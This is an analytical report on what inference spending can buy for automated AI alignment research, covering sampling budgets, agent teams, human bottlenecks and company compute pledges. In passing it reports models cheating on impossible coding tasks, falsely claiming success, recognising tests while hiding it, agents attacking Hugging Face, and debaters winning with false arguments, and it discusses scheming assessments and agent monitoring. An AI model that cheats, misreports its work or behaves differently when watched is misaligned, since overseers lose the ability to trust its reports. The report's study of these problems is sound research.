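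One of the benchmarks has 100 software tasks with a limit of 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on its answers and five without. If every attempt reached the limit, each model would use 30 billion tokens. That would cost $6,000 even at the $0.20 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for cached input to Opus 5.5, and output would add a lot more.

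McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Separate attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools, and least when the agent worked in an environment that kept its earlier changes, presumably because each new attempt had to repeat that work. By this logic, an agent that trains models should get long runs, while one that asks a target model unrelated questions can use several shorter ones.

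The gains may be smaller in an audit, because an agent looking for an unknown behaviour gets no feedback on whether its answers are right. In one version of the experiment, the software gave the model this feedback after each answer, so the model could retry only when an answer was wrong.

More tokens do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) reports that doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no improvement. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, only 19% of failed attempts had reached the lower limit, so a higher one could not have helped the rest. *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) found that success on Cybench rose with the budget, but that a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive task. Newer models may explain the difference on Cybench. Counting how many failed runs reached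 the limit is an easy way to check whether a higher one could help.

### Do teams of agents beat independent runs?

Agents can work together by debating an answer or dividing up a task. Such teams often score higher than a single model, but they use many more tokens. Suppose five agents each answer a question, read the other four answers and then answer again. If questions and answers are equally long, this uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

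Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team of agents beat a single model that answered once. In 53 of these (43%), the team was no longer ahead when the single model could also answer several times. In one of the studies, accuracy was 67.0% for one answer, 71.5% for a debate among five agents and 74.7% for a simple vote among five answers. The vote used only the first round of the debate, so it also needed less compute.

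Other additions have the same problem. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that help web agents reuse what they learned on earlier tasks. Overall, a plain agent matched or beat all three when it could spend the same total on extra steps. Ding and colleagues, who cite this result, also say that working out useful information once, in advance, and reusing it for many related questions does save money. The literature survey that Anthropic's August agents shared applies a similar idea.

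Discussion can help agents more when they have different information, as when auditing agents have different tools or read different training files. If all the agents receive the same prompt, discussion can't add information, although the extra reasoning may still help.

Teamwork helped, at least partly, in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and let them look anywhere in 15 projects. They found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found three times as many per token, but about half of its finds were in code the independent agents had not been assigned. Without those, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the two methods together found more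 than either one alone.

### Is it worth asking a judge more than once?

Repeated sampling can also make transcript judging more reliable if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges like the one in the earlier review example decided by majority vote and their errors were independent, they would catch 97% of bad transcripts instead of 90%, and wrongly flag 0.7% of good ones instead of 5%.

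If 2% of 1,000 transcripts are bad, the number of flags would fall from 67 to about 27. At $75 per flag, this would save about $3,000 of reviewers' time. The two extra judges would cost about $320, based on an estimate of 16 cents per transcript for Petri's judge with Opus 5.5.

Asking one Claude model to judge the same output three times would be close to useless, because the Claude judges in the Bloom study gave nearly the same score each time they reread it. The money would be better spent on judges from different developers, whose mistakes are more likely to differ.

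### Cheap explorers with a strong reviewer

A team can also use different models for different parts of a job. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in game worlds, such as walls that a player can walk through. This isn't safety research, but it resembles an audit because an agent has to find the right place, provoke the fault and recognise it.

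A small model trained to explore provoked 65.7% of the faults but recognised only 19.0% of those. The frontier model Gemini 4 Argon provoked 85.0% and recognised 61.3%. When six small explorers recorded what they saw and Gemini reviewed the recordings, they solved 55.9% of tasks at about $0.70 per task, compared with 54.9% at $3.23 for Gemini working alone.

The real saving is smaller because the prices leave out caching and the cost of training the explorers. Caching would cut costs most when Gemini works alone, because it keeps rereading a growing history. Training took thousands of example runs by Gemini. In one of the two types of world, only 31% of the examples were good enough to use, so the 1,798 accepted ones took about 5,800 attempts. If each attempt cost as much as a normal audit, the total was nearly $19,000, and it would take about 7,400 audits with the explorers to save that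 much.

For a safety team, a cheap model with no extra training is the more practical explorer. AuditBench's helper model already works a little like this, and the investigator interprets the results.

### Three ways to spend $1,000

Suppose a team has $1,000 for model calls and wants to check 40 versions of a model for a hidden behaviour. It can spend $25 on each version. An ordinary run has 100 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and the agent writes half of them.

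We also assume that an ordinary run with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds 13% of the time, as Anthropic's 2025 agent did. The last three columns show how often a single run would have to succeed to match ten ordinary runs.

| Use of the $25 | Cost per run | Runs per version | If a correct answer is easy to recognise | If selection is as poor as the super-agent's | If nobody can tell which answer is correct |
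|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More samples: Opus 5.5, 100 steps | $2.49 | 10 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Stronger model: Claude Fable 5.2, 100 steps | $3.99 | 6 | 21% | 21% | 13% |
| Longer run: Opus 5.5, 400 steps | $21.96 | 1 | 75% | 42% | 13% |

*The investigator's calls only, at late 2026 prices with caching. The estimate assumes that writing to Fable's cache costs 25% more than ordinary input, as it does for Opus.*

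The stronger model is a realistic choice because it costs only 60% more per run. The difference is small because cached input, which makes up much of the bill, costs the same for both models. The longer run looks like poor value if answers are easy to check. It has four times as many steps but costs nearly nine times as much, because the agent keeps rereading a growing history.

The last column shows the opposite result. If the team must pick a report at random, ten runs are no better than one, and any improvement in the quality of a single run is worth having.

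Reading the reports would cost far more than producing them. At 30 minutes per report and $150 an hour, reading the 400 reports from the ordinary runs would cost $30,000, compared with $18,000 for the 240 Fable reports and $3,000 for the 40 long ones. Taking more samples therefore makes sense only if software can discard most of the failures.

### Choosing between them

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared common methods on eight open models, using more than 30 billion tokens, and found that no method was best for every task.

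More samples are best when success is easy to check, a single run seldom succeeds, and different runs fail for different reasons. At a 5% success rate, 45 independent runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 60%, three runs give 94%, so a fourth adds little.

A stronger model is best when every run fails for the same reason, such as misreading the evidence. It is also the safer choice when nobody can check the answers automatically, or when people have to read all of them. Longer runs are best when agents reach the token limit while still making progress and would have to repeat much of their work if restarted.

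A small pilot can show which case applies. The team could run the ordinary agent five times on each of ten models with known hidden behaviours, such as those in AuditBench, which would cost about $125 at $2.49 per run. If most behaviours turn up in one or two of the five runs, the rest of the money should go on more samples. If some turn up every time and the others never do, more samples will not help, and the team should try a stronger model or a different tool.

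## Which parts of safety research can compute take over from researchers?

Stronger models, longer runs and more samples speed up only the work that agents do. If people still have to do part of a project, that part limits how fast the project can go.

Suppose agents take over a fraction *f* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people did. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

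This is Amdahl's law, from parallel computing. Even if the agents take no time, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Handing over 80% of the work makes a project at most five times as fast, however much a team spends on inference.

| Share of work handed over | Agents take no time | Agents are ten times as fast as people | Agents take no time, but people need 10% of the original project time to check the work |
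|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0× | 1.8× | 1.7× |
| 80% | 5.0× | 3.6× | 3.3× |
| 90% | 10× | 5.3× | 5.0× |
| 99% | 100× | 9.2× | 9.1× |

Raising the automated share of the work from 80% to 90% doubles the maximum speedup, and each further step adds more than the last. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that this gives AI companies a strong reason to remove people from the process. They cite a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. A model that worked instantly would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast, while a person who replied instantly would make it five times as fast. Some of that waiting may be sessions left open overnight, so the real gain from faster replies could be smaller.

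By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. If people spent no time on that 26% and got no help with the rest, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure is probably higher, because in more than 90% of the work Claude did at least large parts under close direction. This doesn't imply a tenfold speed-up, since people still had to direct Claude. These figures cover all of the company's AI research, not just safety.

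The limit applies to a project with a fixed scope. Agents also let a team attempt work that nobody would have done by hand, such as trying 150 training methods for one problem.

### What makes research easy to hand over?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Research is easiest to evaluate when it has a score, because a researcher only has to check whether the number went up. Capability research, which tries to make models more able, has many such scores. Alignment research has some too, including those that Anthropic's automated researchers worked to improve.

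Ordinary empirical research takes more judgement, because a reviewer has to decide whether an experiment was well designed, what the result means and what to try next. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is research of this kind. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating such research because people have a good record of judging similar work in physics and biology, where further experiments or mathematics can settle many disputes.

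Conceptual research, such as identifying new threats, planning an overall strategy and arguing from mixed evidence that a system is safe, has neither of these checks. People can only judge it by thinking and arguing about it, and in philosophy and politics that method often leaves disagreements unresolved.

The boundary between conceptual and empirical research moves over time. Ideas about deceptive models were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now test many of them on real models. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research in this sense, because it made testable predictions.

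Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to need conceptual work, but thinks automated empirical research could help automate that conceptual work. Agents could run many experiments on methods for judging difficult work, such as having two models debate a question. They could also study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Better interpretability might show whether a model is honestly trying to do good research.

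This is a reasonable plan, but nobody has shown that the last step works. A method that helps people judge answers in physics may not help them judge a safety strategy, because there is no answer key to test it against. Carlsmith also worries that alignment, a young field, has few experts and few examples to train on, and that a company might not give the work enough time, staff or computing.

### How could agents produce a convincing but wrong safety case?

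The most detailed argument for caution is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and three colleagues at UK AISI. They assume that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging anything. The argument goes as follows:

1. A company uses each generation of agents to work out how to align the next. Before deploying the new generation, it needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
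2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would mean giving a possibly dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. They must then combine many results into one estimate.
3. These tasks have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic mistakes when judging them. If people train agents by rewarding work that looks right, the errors that remain will be the ones that people don't notice.
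4. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to abandon it. An error in a safety assessment may come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues think that agents' errors will be harder to find than those of human researchers, which also sometimes go undetected. Agents make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model that it is being tested. Future agents may also use arguments that no person can follow.

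The errors that models make today are often easier to catch. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A reviewer who knows that the task is impossible can spot either error immediately.

Other errors can survive determined checking. Irving, a co-author of the paper, described an example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. In experiments at OpenAI, two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong. The researchers fixed several other weaknesses in the debates but couldn't fix this one.

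### Why might more research not bring more confidence?

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that the next generation of agents isn't scheming. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a team starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agents are scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if they aren't. Ten independent papers would lower the team's estimate to about 0.1%.

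Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would have had the same results either way. After ten papers, the chance of scheming is

(0.1 + 0.9/2¹⁰) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9/2¹⁰) = 9.2%

A thousand more papers with the same assumption would reduce the chance of scheming only to 9.1%. But if the team tested the assumption and cut the chance that it was false to 1%, the original ten papers would bring the chance of scheming down to 1.1%. A team with money left over should therefore spend it on testing shared assumptions, or on studies that don't depend on them. Both are difficult, however, if nobody has noticed the shared assumption.

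A good reply is that people can trust agents' papers less. A team that allowed for shared errors would put the chance of scheming at 9% instead of 0.1%. Automated research would then be disappointing, because a huge number of papers would change few people's views, but it wouldn't cause false confidence.

The reply weakens the claim that automation leads to catastrophic mistakes, but the plan still fails because a 9% chance of scheming is far too high for deployment. The reply also holds only if a company knows how much to discount the evidence, and would still discount it when a competitor was about to release a new model.

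Two of the paper's four authors, Irving and Pfau, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to invest heavily in automated alignment research. It is initially seeking $100–150 million and hopes to combine experiments with mathematical theory so that each can expose false progress in the other. This should catch some errors that experiments alone would miss, but the proofs will describe simplified systems and can't guarantee that a real one is safe. Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time.

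### How well have the forecasts held up?

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Africa, March 2026) divides alignment research into four categories and forecasts when agents will take over each one.

| Type of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months | Largely true at the leading companies |
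| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for a particular behaviour | Agents can take over machine-learning experiments by mid-2027, in the middle scenario | Already happening where software can score the result |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining deception well enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI help, and no sudden change within 18 months | Undecided, but models still seem weak |
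| Strategic judgement | Deciding which risks the field should study | Last to be automated | Still done mainly by people |

The first forecast has held up best. In November, Pistillo and colleagues reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and concluded that companies were close to handing this kind of work over to AI entirely.

The date for open-ended work was probably too late. Africa based it on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time. The best models had a horizon of roughly 14.5 hours in March, though Africa thought that figure was too high. With a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would reach about 43 hours by the start of October.

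Africa describes 43 hours as about two days, but METR counts hours of human work, so 43 hours is more than a normal working week. On Africa's assumptions, models would reach week-long tasks in October 2026 rather than mid-2027. The assumed rate of progress still looks reasonable, since Pistillo and colleagues also give a doubling time of roughly four months.

Africa also expected well-defined work in mathematics and theory to lag 6–12 months behind machine-learning experiments. This was too pessimistic, since by June Resolution could cite an AI disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly the same distance apart. But Resolution also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models certainly lack the research judgement of the best people. Even when an agent can prove theorems, someone still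 has to decide which ones would make an AI system safer.

People still make the main strategic decisions at AI companies, although this may be changing. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

### Can a team buy better research ideas?

Africa found hardly any measurements of whether models can turn vague concerns into good questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since measured something close to this in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models access to papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research. The models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, and the team compared these with the papers people published in 2026.

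The comparison covered the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. As a baseline, the team measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The models' proposals reached only 18% of that level. They often addressed the same problems as human researchers but seldom took the same concrete approaches.

Producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap, which suggests that repeated sampling can't make up for poor research judgement.

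Zhong and colleagues tested whether the models' proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas that researchers had missed. They asked experts to review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest. Overall, the models' proposals trailed the human papers most on expected chance of success.

Most of the models were small or cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a frontier model might do better. But the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the newer ones did, so judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically with each release. None of the four areas was AI safety, which has fewer papers to learn from and less agreement about what counts as progress.

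### Does automation help capability research more?

If agents speed up capability research more than safety research, cheaper inference could increase overall risk. Lermen argues that this is likely, mainly because capability research is easier to score. When SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, came out in 2024, the best models solved about 20% of its problems. By early 2026, several solved more than 85%. Agents can work directly towards a score like that, and a model can't fake high ability.

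A model can fake good behaviour if it recognises a test. Lermen cites measurements of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggesting that it recognised tests in 29% of transcripts, although its output mentioned this in only about 1%. Alignment researchers also have to answer questions that capability researchers can avoid, such as what an AI system should do when two people with authority over it disagree.

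*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the same reason for thinking that safety may be harder to speed up. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, adds that people can learn from failure more safely in capabilities research than in alignment. A company can release a product, see whether it makes money and improve the next one, but if it released a misaligned superintelligence, the catastrophe would leave it no chance to correct the training.

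By Amdahl's law, a modest difference in the share of research that agents can take over has a large effect on the maximum speedup. If agents did 95% of capability research and 80% of alignment research, capability research could speed up at most twentyfold and alignment research at most fivefold.

Computing shortages may narrow the gap between capability and safety research. Capability researchers often need large training runs to test an idea, and extra agents don't shorten those runs. Many safety experiments are much smaller, like the half-hour training runs in Anthropic's August study. Carlsmith points out that difficulty judging agents' work also slows capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve that problem.

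The gains also vary within safety research. Agents can help a great deal with testing models for dangerous capabilities and with AI control, which develops safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to cause harm. Both involve a lot of engineering. Work on what "aligned" should mean will probably gain much less because it has no comparable way to check progress.

Capability research probably has the advantage over safety research now, because its results are easier to check and companies have more reason to pay for it. But safety research could still succeed, even if it moves more slowly, by solving the problems of each new generation of models before that generation arrives.

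### What can money buy now?

| Task | What inference can buy in late 2026 | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running specified experiments | Nearly all of it | Check a sample of the results |
| Reducing a bad behaviour that good benchmarks measure | Most of the search for a method | Choose the benchmarks and look for cheating |
| Proving a clearly stated theorem | Much of the work | Decide what is worth proving |
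| Exploring a question with no single score | Many experiments and possible explanations | Judge which explanations hold up |
| Turning a concern into a testable question | Drafts and criticism | Choose the version that captures the concern |
| Deciding whether a new system is safe to deploy | Evidence and summaries | Weigh the evidence and take the decision |

A team can move some problems up this table by finding a good way to measure them. If the measure is hard to game, finding it is often a better use of researchers' time than doing work an agent could do.

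Africa recommends that funders stop paying mainly for people to run experiments and spend more on senior researchers with good judgement. Amdahl's law supports this, since the work that people still do limits how fast the research as a whole can go. But Resolution says that people acquire research judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring, and it doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need much mentoring. Junior researchers have traditionally gained much of that experience by running experiments, so it may be worth paying some of them to do so even when an agent would be cheaper.

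## How much inference would automating alignment research at scale take?

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many human alignment researchers a company could match with its own hardware. In his scenario, a developer a few months ahead of its rivals keeps improving its models until the next one would be too dangerous to build. It then uses all its training hardware to run the latest safe model as an alignment researcher.

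The calculation goes like this:

1. The company trains its model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips. At early 2023 levels, and at half the chips' top speed, that comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations.
2. By a common rule for dividing computing between model size and data, this is enough for a model with 11 trillion parameters, trained on about 220 trillion tokens.
3. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it. The same hardware can therefore run 660 trillion tokens in a year, or roughly 20 million a second.
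4. Finnveden assumes that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a researcher's work, and that the model produces them as ten parallel streams of ten tokens.
5. Each stream produces 50 tokens a second, so a simulated researcher does five seconds of work every second. Hardware also runs for 24 hours a day while a person works for eight, which makes 15 months of work per calendar month.

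Each simulated researcher uses 500 tokens a second (ten streams at 50 tokens a second each), so 20 million tokens a second would run 40,000 of them. Finnveden gives a figure of 15,000 researchers.

The lower number appears to be a mistake. His footnote starts from a more exact 23 million tokens a second, which is 230,000 seconds of research every second, and divides by 15. But the 15 includes a factor of three for working hours that the 230,000 leaves out. Dividing by five instead gives 46,000 researchers. Together they would do as much work as 690,000 people working eight hours a day, three times what Finnveden's figures imply.

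Larger models would allow more automated researchers. Finnveden considers a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute in four months instead of twelve. Training it would take 3,000 times as much hardware, but the model would be only about 32 times as large, so the company could run roughly 100 times as many copies on that hardware. He assumes that each copy would still produce 50 tokens a second.

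### How much depends on the 100 tokens?

Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. If it is wrong and each researcher still uses ten streams, the number of simulated researchers stays at 46,000 but their speed changes, as the table shows.

| Tokens per second of human work | Months of work per calendar month | Equivalent number of people | Token cost of one hour of human work |
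|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 6.9 million | $0.72 |
| 100 | 15 | 690,000 | $7.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 69,000 | $72 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 6,900 | $720 |

*The last column assumes $20 per million output tokens, the late 2026 price used above for Claude Opus 5.5. It leaves out input tokens and experiments.*

At that price, a researcher paid $150 an hour is cheaper than the model if the model uses more than about 2,100 tokens to do one second of the researcher's work.

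Anthropic's August study allows a rough check of Finnveden's guess. Its teams of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and each person had up to eight hours to produce one. At $4 an hour, an agent could write at most 200,000 tokens an hour. A team therefore used up to 6.4 million tokens to outdo eight hours of human work, or about 220 tokens per second of that work. This is close to Finnveden's guess, but the comparison favoured the agents and covered only work that software could score. Work that nobody can score could take far more tokens, or no number of tokens might be enough.

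Finnveden's estimate also leaves no hardware for experiments. In Anthropic's largest August runs, training GPUs accounted for about 80% of the estimated cost. If experiments took 80% of the hardware in his scenario, the number of researchers would fall from 46,000 to about 9,200.

### How many tokens can today's chips produce?

The research group Epoch AI published a newer estimate of supply in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It calculated how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run a model like Kimi K2.6. This open-weight model has a trillion parameters and uses only some of them for each token.

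| Length of each request | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 20 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million |

Long requests reduce output fortyfold because the chips first have to process all the input and then reread stored data about it for every new token. Research agents usually work with long histories, so the last row is the most relevant. Its figure is still 25 times Finnveden's 20 million.

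If alignment research got 1% of that capacity, it would have 5 million tokens a second. If matching one second of human work took 100 tokens, this would equal the work of 150,000 people. At 10,000 tokens, it would equal the work of 1,500 people, which might still be a large addition to the field.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold a year in 2023.

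If capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, making up for a hundredfold error in the token figure would take about three years. The guess in Finnveden's fourth step therefore matters more than the exact number of chips.

Alignment researchers would have to compete for this capacity. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and expected a shortage to raise the price of frontier models. The demand estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on the number of tokens that Google processes, many of which are probably used for short summaries of search results.

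### What would $1 billion a year buy?

A second way to estimate the scale is from what agents have actually cost. The April study's $22 per agent-hour covers model calls and the training of small models. At that rate, $1 billion buys about 45 million agent-hours, or 5,200 agents running nonstop for a year. At $150 an hour, the same money buys 6.7 million hours of human work, or about 3,300 work-years of 2,000 hours. At these rates, an agent that achieves more than 15% as much per hour as a person gets more done per dollar.

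Other measurements give quite different numbers of agents. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month for 100 coding agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts this at $13,000 per agent, or about $18 an hour if each ran continuously. An optimised setup would have cost $300,000, or about $4 per agent per hour.

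OpenAI's researchers seem to use more expensive agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a tenth of the staff used more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940, because the top tenth contributes at least $700 to it and the next 40% at least $240. The organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each human workday, so an agent-hour cost at least $38 if all these figures describe the same period.

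| Basis | Cost per agent-hour | Agents that $1 billion runs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| August study, model calls only | $4 | 28,500 |
| Steinberger's coding agents, model calls only | $18 | 6,400 |
| August study, large models, calls and GPUs (estimated) | $20 | 5,700 |
| April study, calls and training of small models | $22 | 5,200 |
| OpenAI's researchers, model calls only | at least $38 | at most 3,000 |

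*All figures are from 2026 and exclude human time. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the customer price.*

A billion dollars is a large sum for safety research, but it is small compared with what a leading AI company spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, and a billion dollars would be about 2.5% of that.

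### Why doesn't this convert into research progress?

More agent-hours bring progress only if there is suitable work for the agents to do. $1 billion would pay for nearly 25,000 runs like the week-long ones in August, which cost about $40,300 each. Those runs needed good benchmarks for every behaviour, and nobody has 25,000 alignment problems with good benchmarks. Repeating runs on the same problem would add little, since the main August runs made most of their gains early.

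The agents would also produce far more than people could check, and they would contribute much less to conceptual work than to experiments.

Spending the money on people would mean finding 3,300 who can do alignment research, and newcomers wouldn't become experienced researchers within a year. The $150 an hour also doesn't cover the agents and GPUs that human researchers would need. In practice a team would pay for both people and compute, so the useful comparison is between hiring one more researcher and giving the existing researchers a larger budget.

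Finnveden lists similar doubts about his estimate. Models have different strengths from people, so some tasks would take far more tokens than others. A company's automated researchers have to be safe, and the company also has to be confident that they are. A more useful model would also be more tempting to steal, and a theft would end the company's lead all at once.

### Why would experiments on frontier models cost far more?

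The April agents trained a student model with 4 billion parameters. Training cost rises roughly in proportion to a model's size if the number of examples stays the same. Suppose half of the $22 went to training, and the agents instead trained a student model that uses 400 billion parameters per token. Training would then cost $1,100 per agent-hour instead of $11, and $1 billion would pay for about 100 agents instead of 5,200.

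The figure of one half is a guess, and frontier developers rarely disclose the size of their models. But unless training was a tiny part of the April cost, experiments on a model that large would use up nearly all the money. Cheaper inference would then barely change how much research the billion could buy.

OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for the final training of released models or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more as agents remove other delays.

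A safety team can avoid some of this cost by testing methods on small models first, but somebody has to pay for at least a few large experiments to find out which methods also work at larger scale.

### How fast is demand from automated research growing?

OpenAI's figures are the best evidence of how much inference AI researchers use when their employer lets them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, read the median daily spending from OpenAI's chart as about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. Epoch AI finds that spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month.

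Spending can't keep doubling every month. Another year at that rate would multiply it 4,096-fold and take the median to about $2.5 million per researcher per day. If spending grew only as fast as the world's capacity to run agents has grown, the median would reach about $2,800 per researcher per day by August 2027.

Part of the increase may come from a change of model. Willison guesses that the jump in late July happened when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Since OpenAI values the tokens at customer prices, switching to a more expensive model raises the dollar figure even if the agents do no more work.

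The heaviest users' current spending is a more useful basis for a forecast than the trend, because it reflects how some people already work. If 1,000 researchers each used $7,000 of inference a day for 250 days a year, they would spend $1.75 billion a year. A team of 25 would spend about $44 million, which is probably a reasonable planning figure for a company that wants a small alignment team to use agents as intensively as its heaviest users do now. These figures exclude GPUs for experiments.

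The need for human involvement still limits how much of this inference is useful. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing for alignment in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would receive 20% of the computing the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's main goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and to solve the problem of controlling much smarter AI systems within the same four years.

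OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it had about 25 people left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Six people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

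The team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and Anthropic's April agents later used that study's measure of success. But one of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI denies breaking the promise. In a 2024 letter, it wrote that the promise had always covered company-wide safety work and that the company was still keeping it. The original announcement doesn't fit this reading well, since it introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence. OpenAI published no account of what counted as safety work, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had kept the promise.

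The pledge was also vague about the amount. According to Kahn, the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The first would have given the team four times as much compute as the second.

Even on a generous reading, the pledge would now give safety a small share of OpenAI's computing. Epoch AI reports that this computing has roughly tripled each year. After three years of that growth, it would be 27 times as large as when the pledge was made, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.7% of the total. A promise of 20% of current computing would be far larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and renting a fifth of that would cost about $6 billion a year at $2 per GPU-hour.

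### What have companies promised since?

OpenAI's current targets cover automated research in general. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to build an automated AI researcher that would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI argues that such a system could also be an automated alignment researcher, but in the announcement it doesn't promise to devote any share of the system's time to alignment.

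OpenAI has disclosed how much compute one of its safety measures uses. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it expanded its monitoring of what agents do and write in their reasoning (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026).

This 20% is a share of the inference being monitored, as The Rundown AI points out, and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. It varies a lot between types of work. If monitored agents used a tenth of the company's computing, monitoring them would take about 2% of the total. Monitoring is part of using agents safely and doesn't fund research into new methods. A team planning its own budget should add it to the price of model calls, which would raise $4 an agent-hour to about $4.80.

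There seems to be no published figure for the share of any leading company's computing that goes to alignment research, so outsiders have to use substitutes such as staff numbers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Staff numbers were a fair guide when humans did most of the work, but they don't reflect the difference between a researcher who uses $50 of inference a day and one who uses $7,000.

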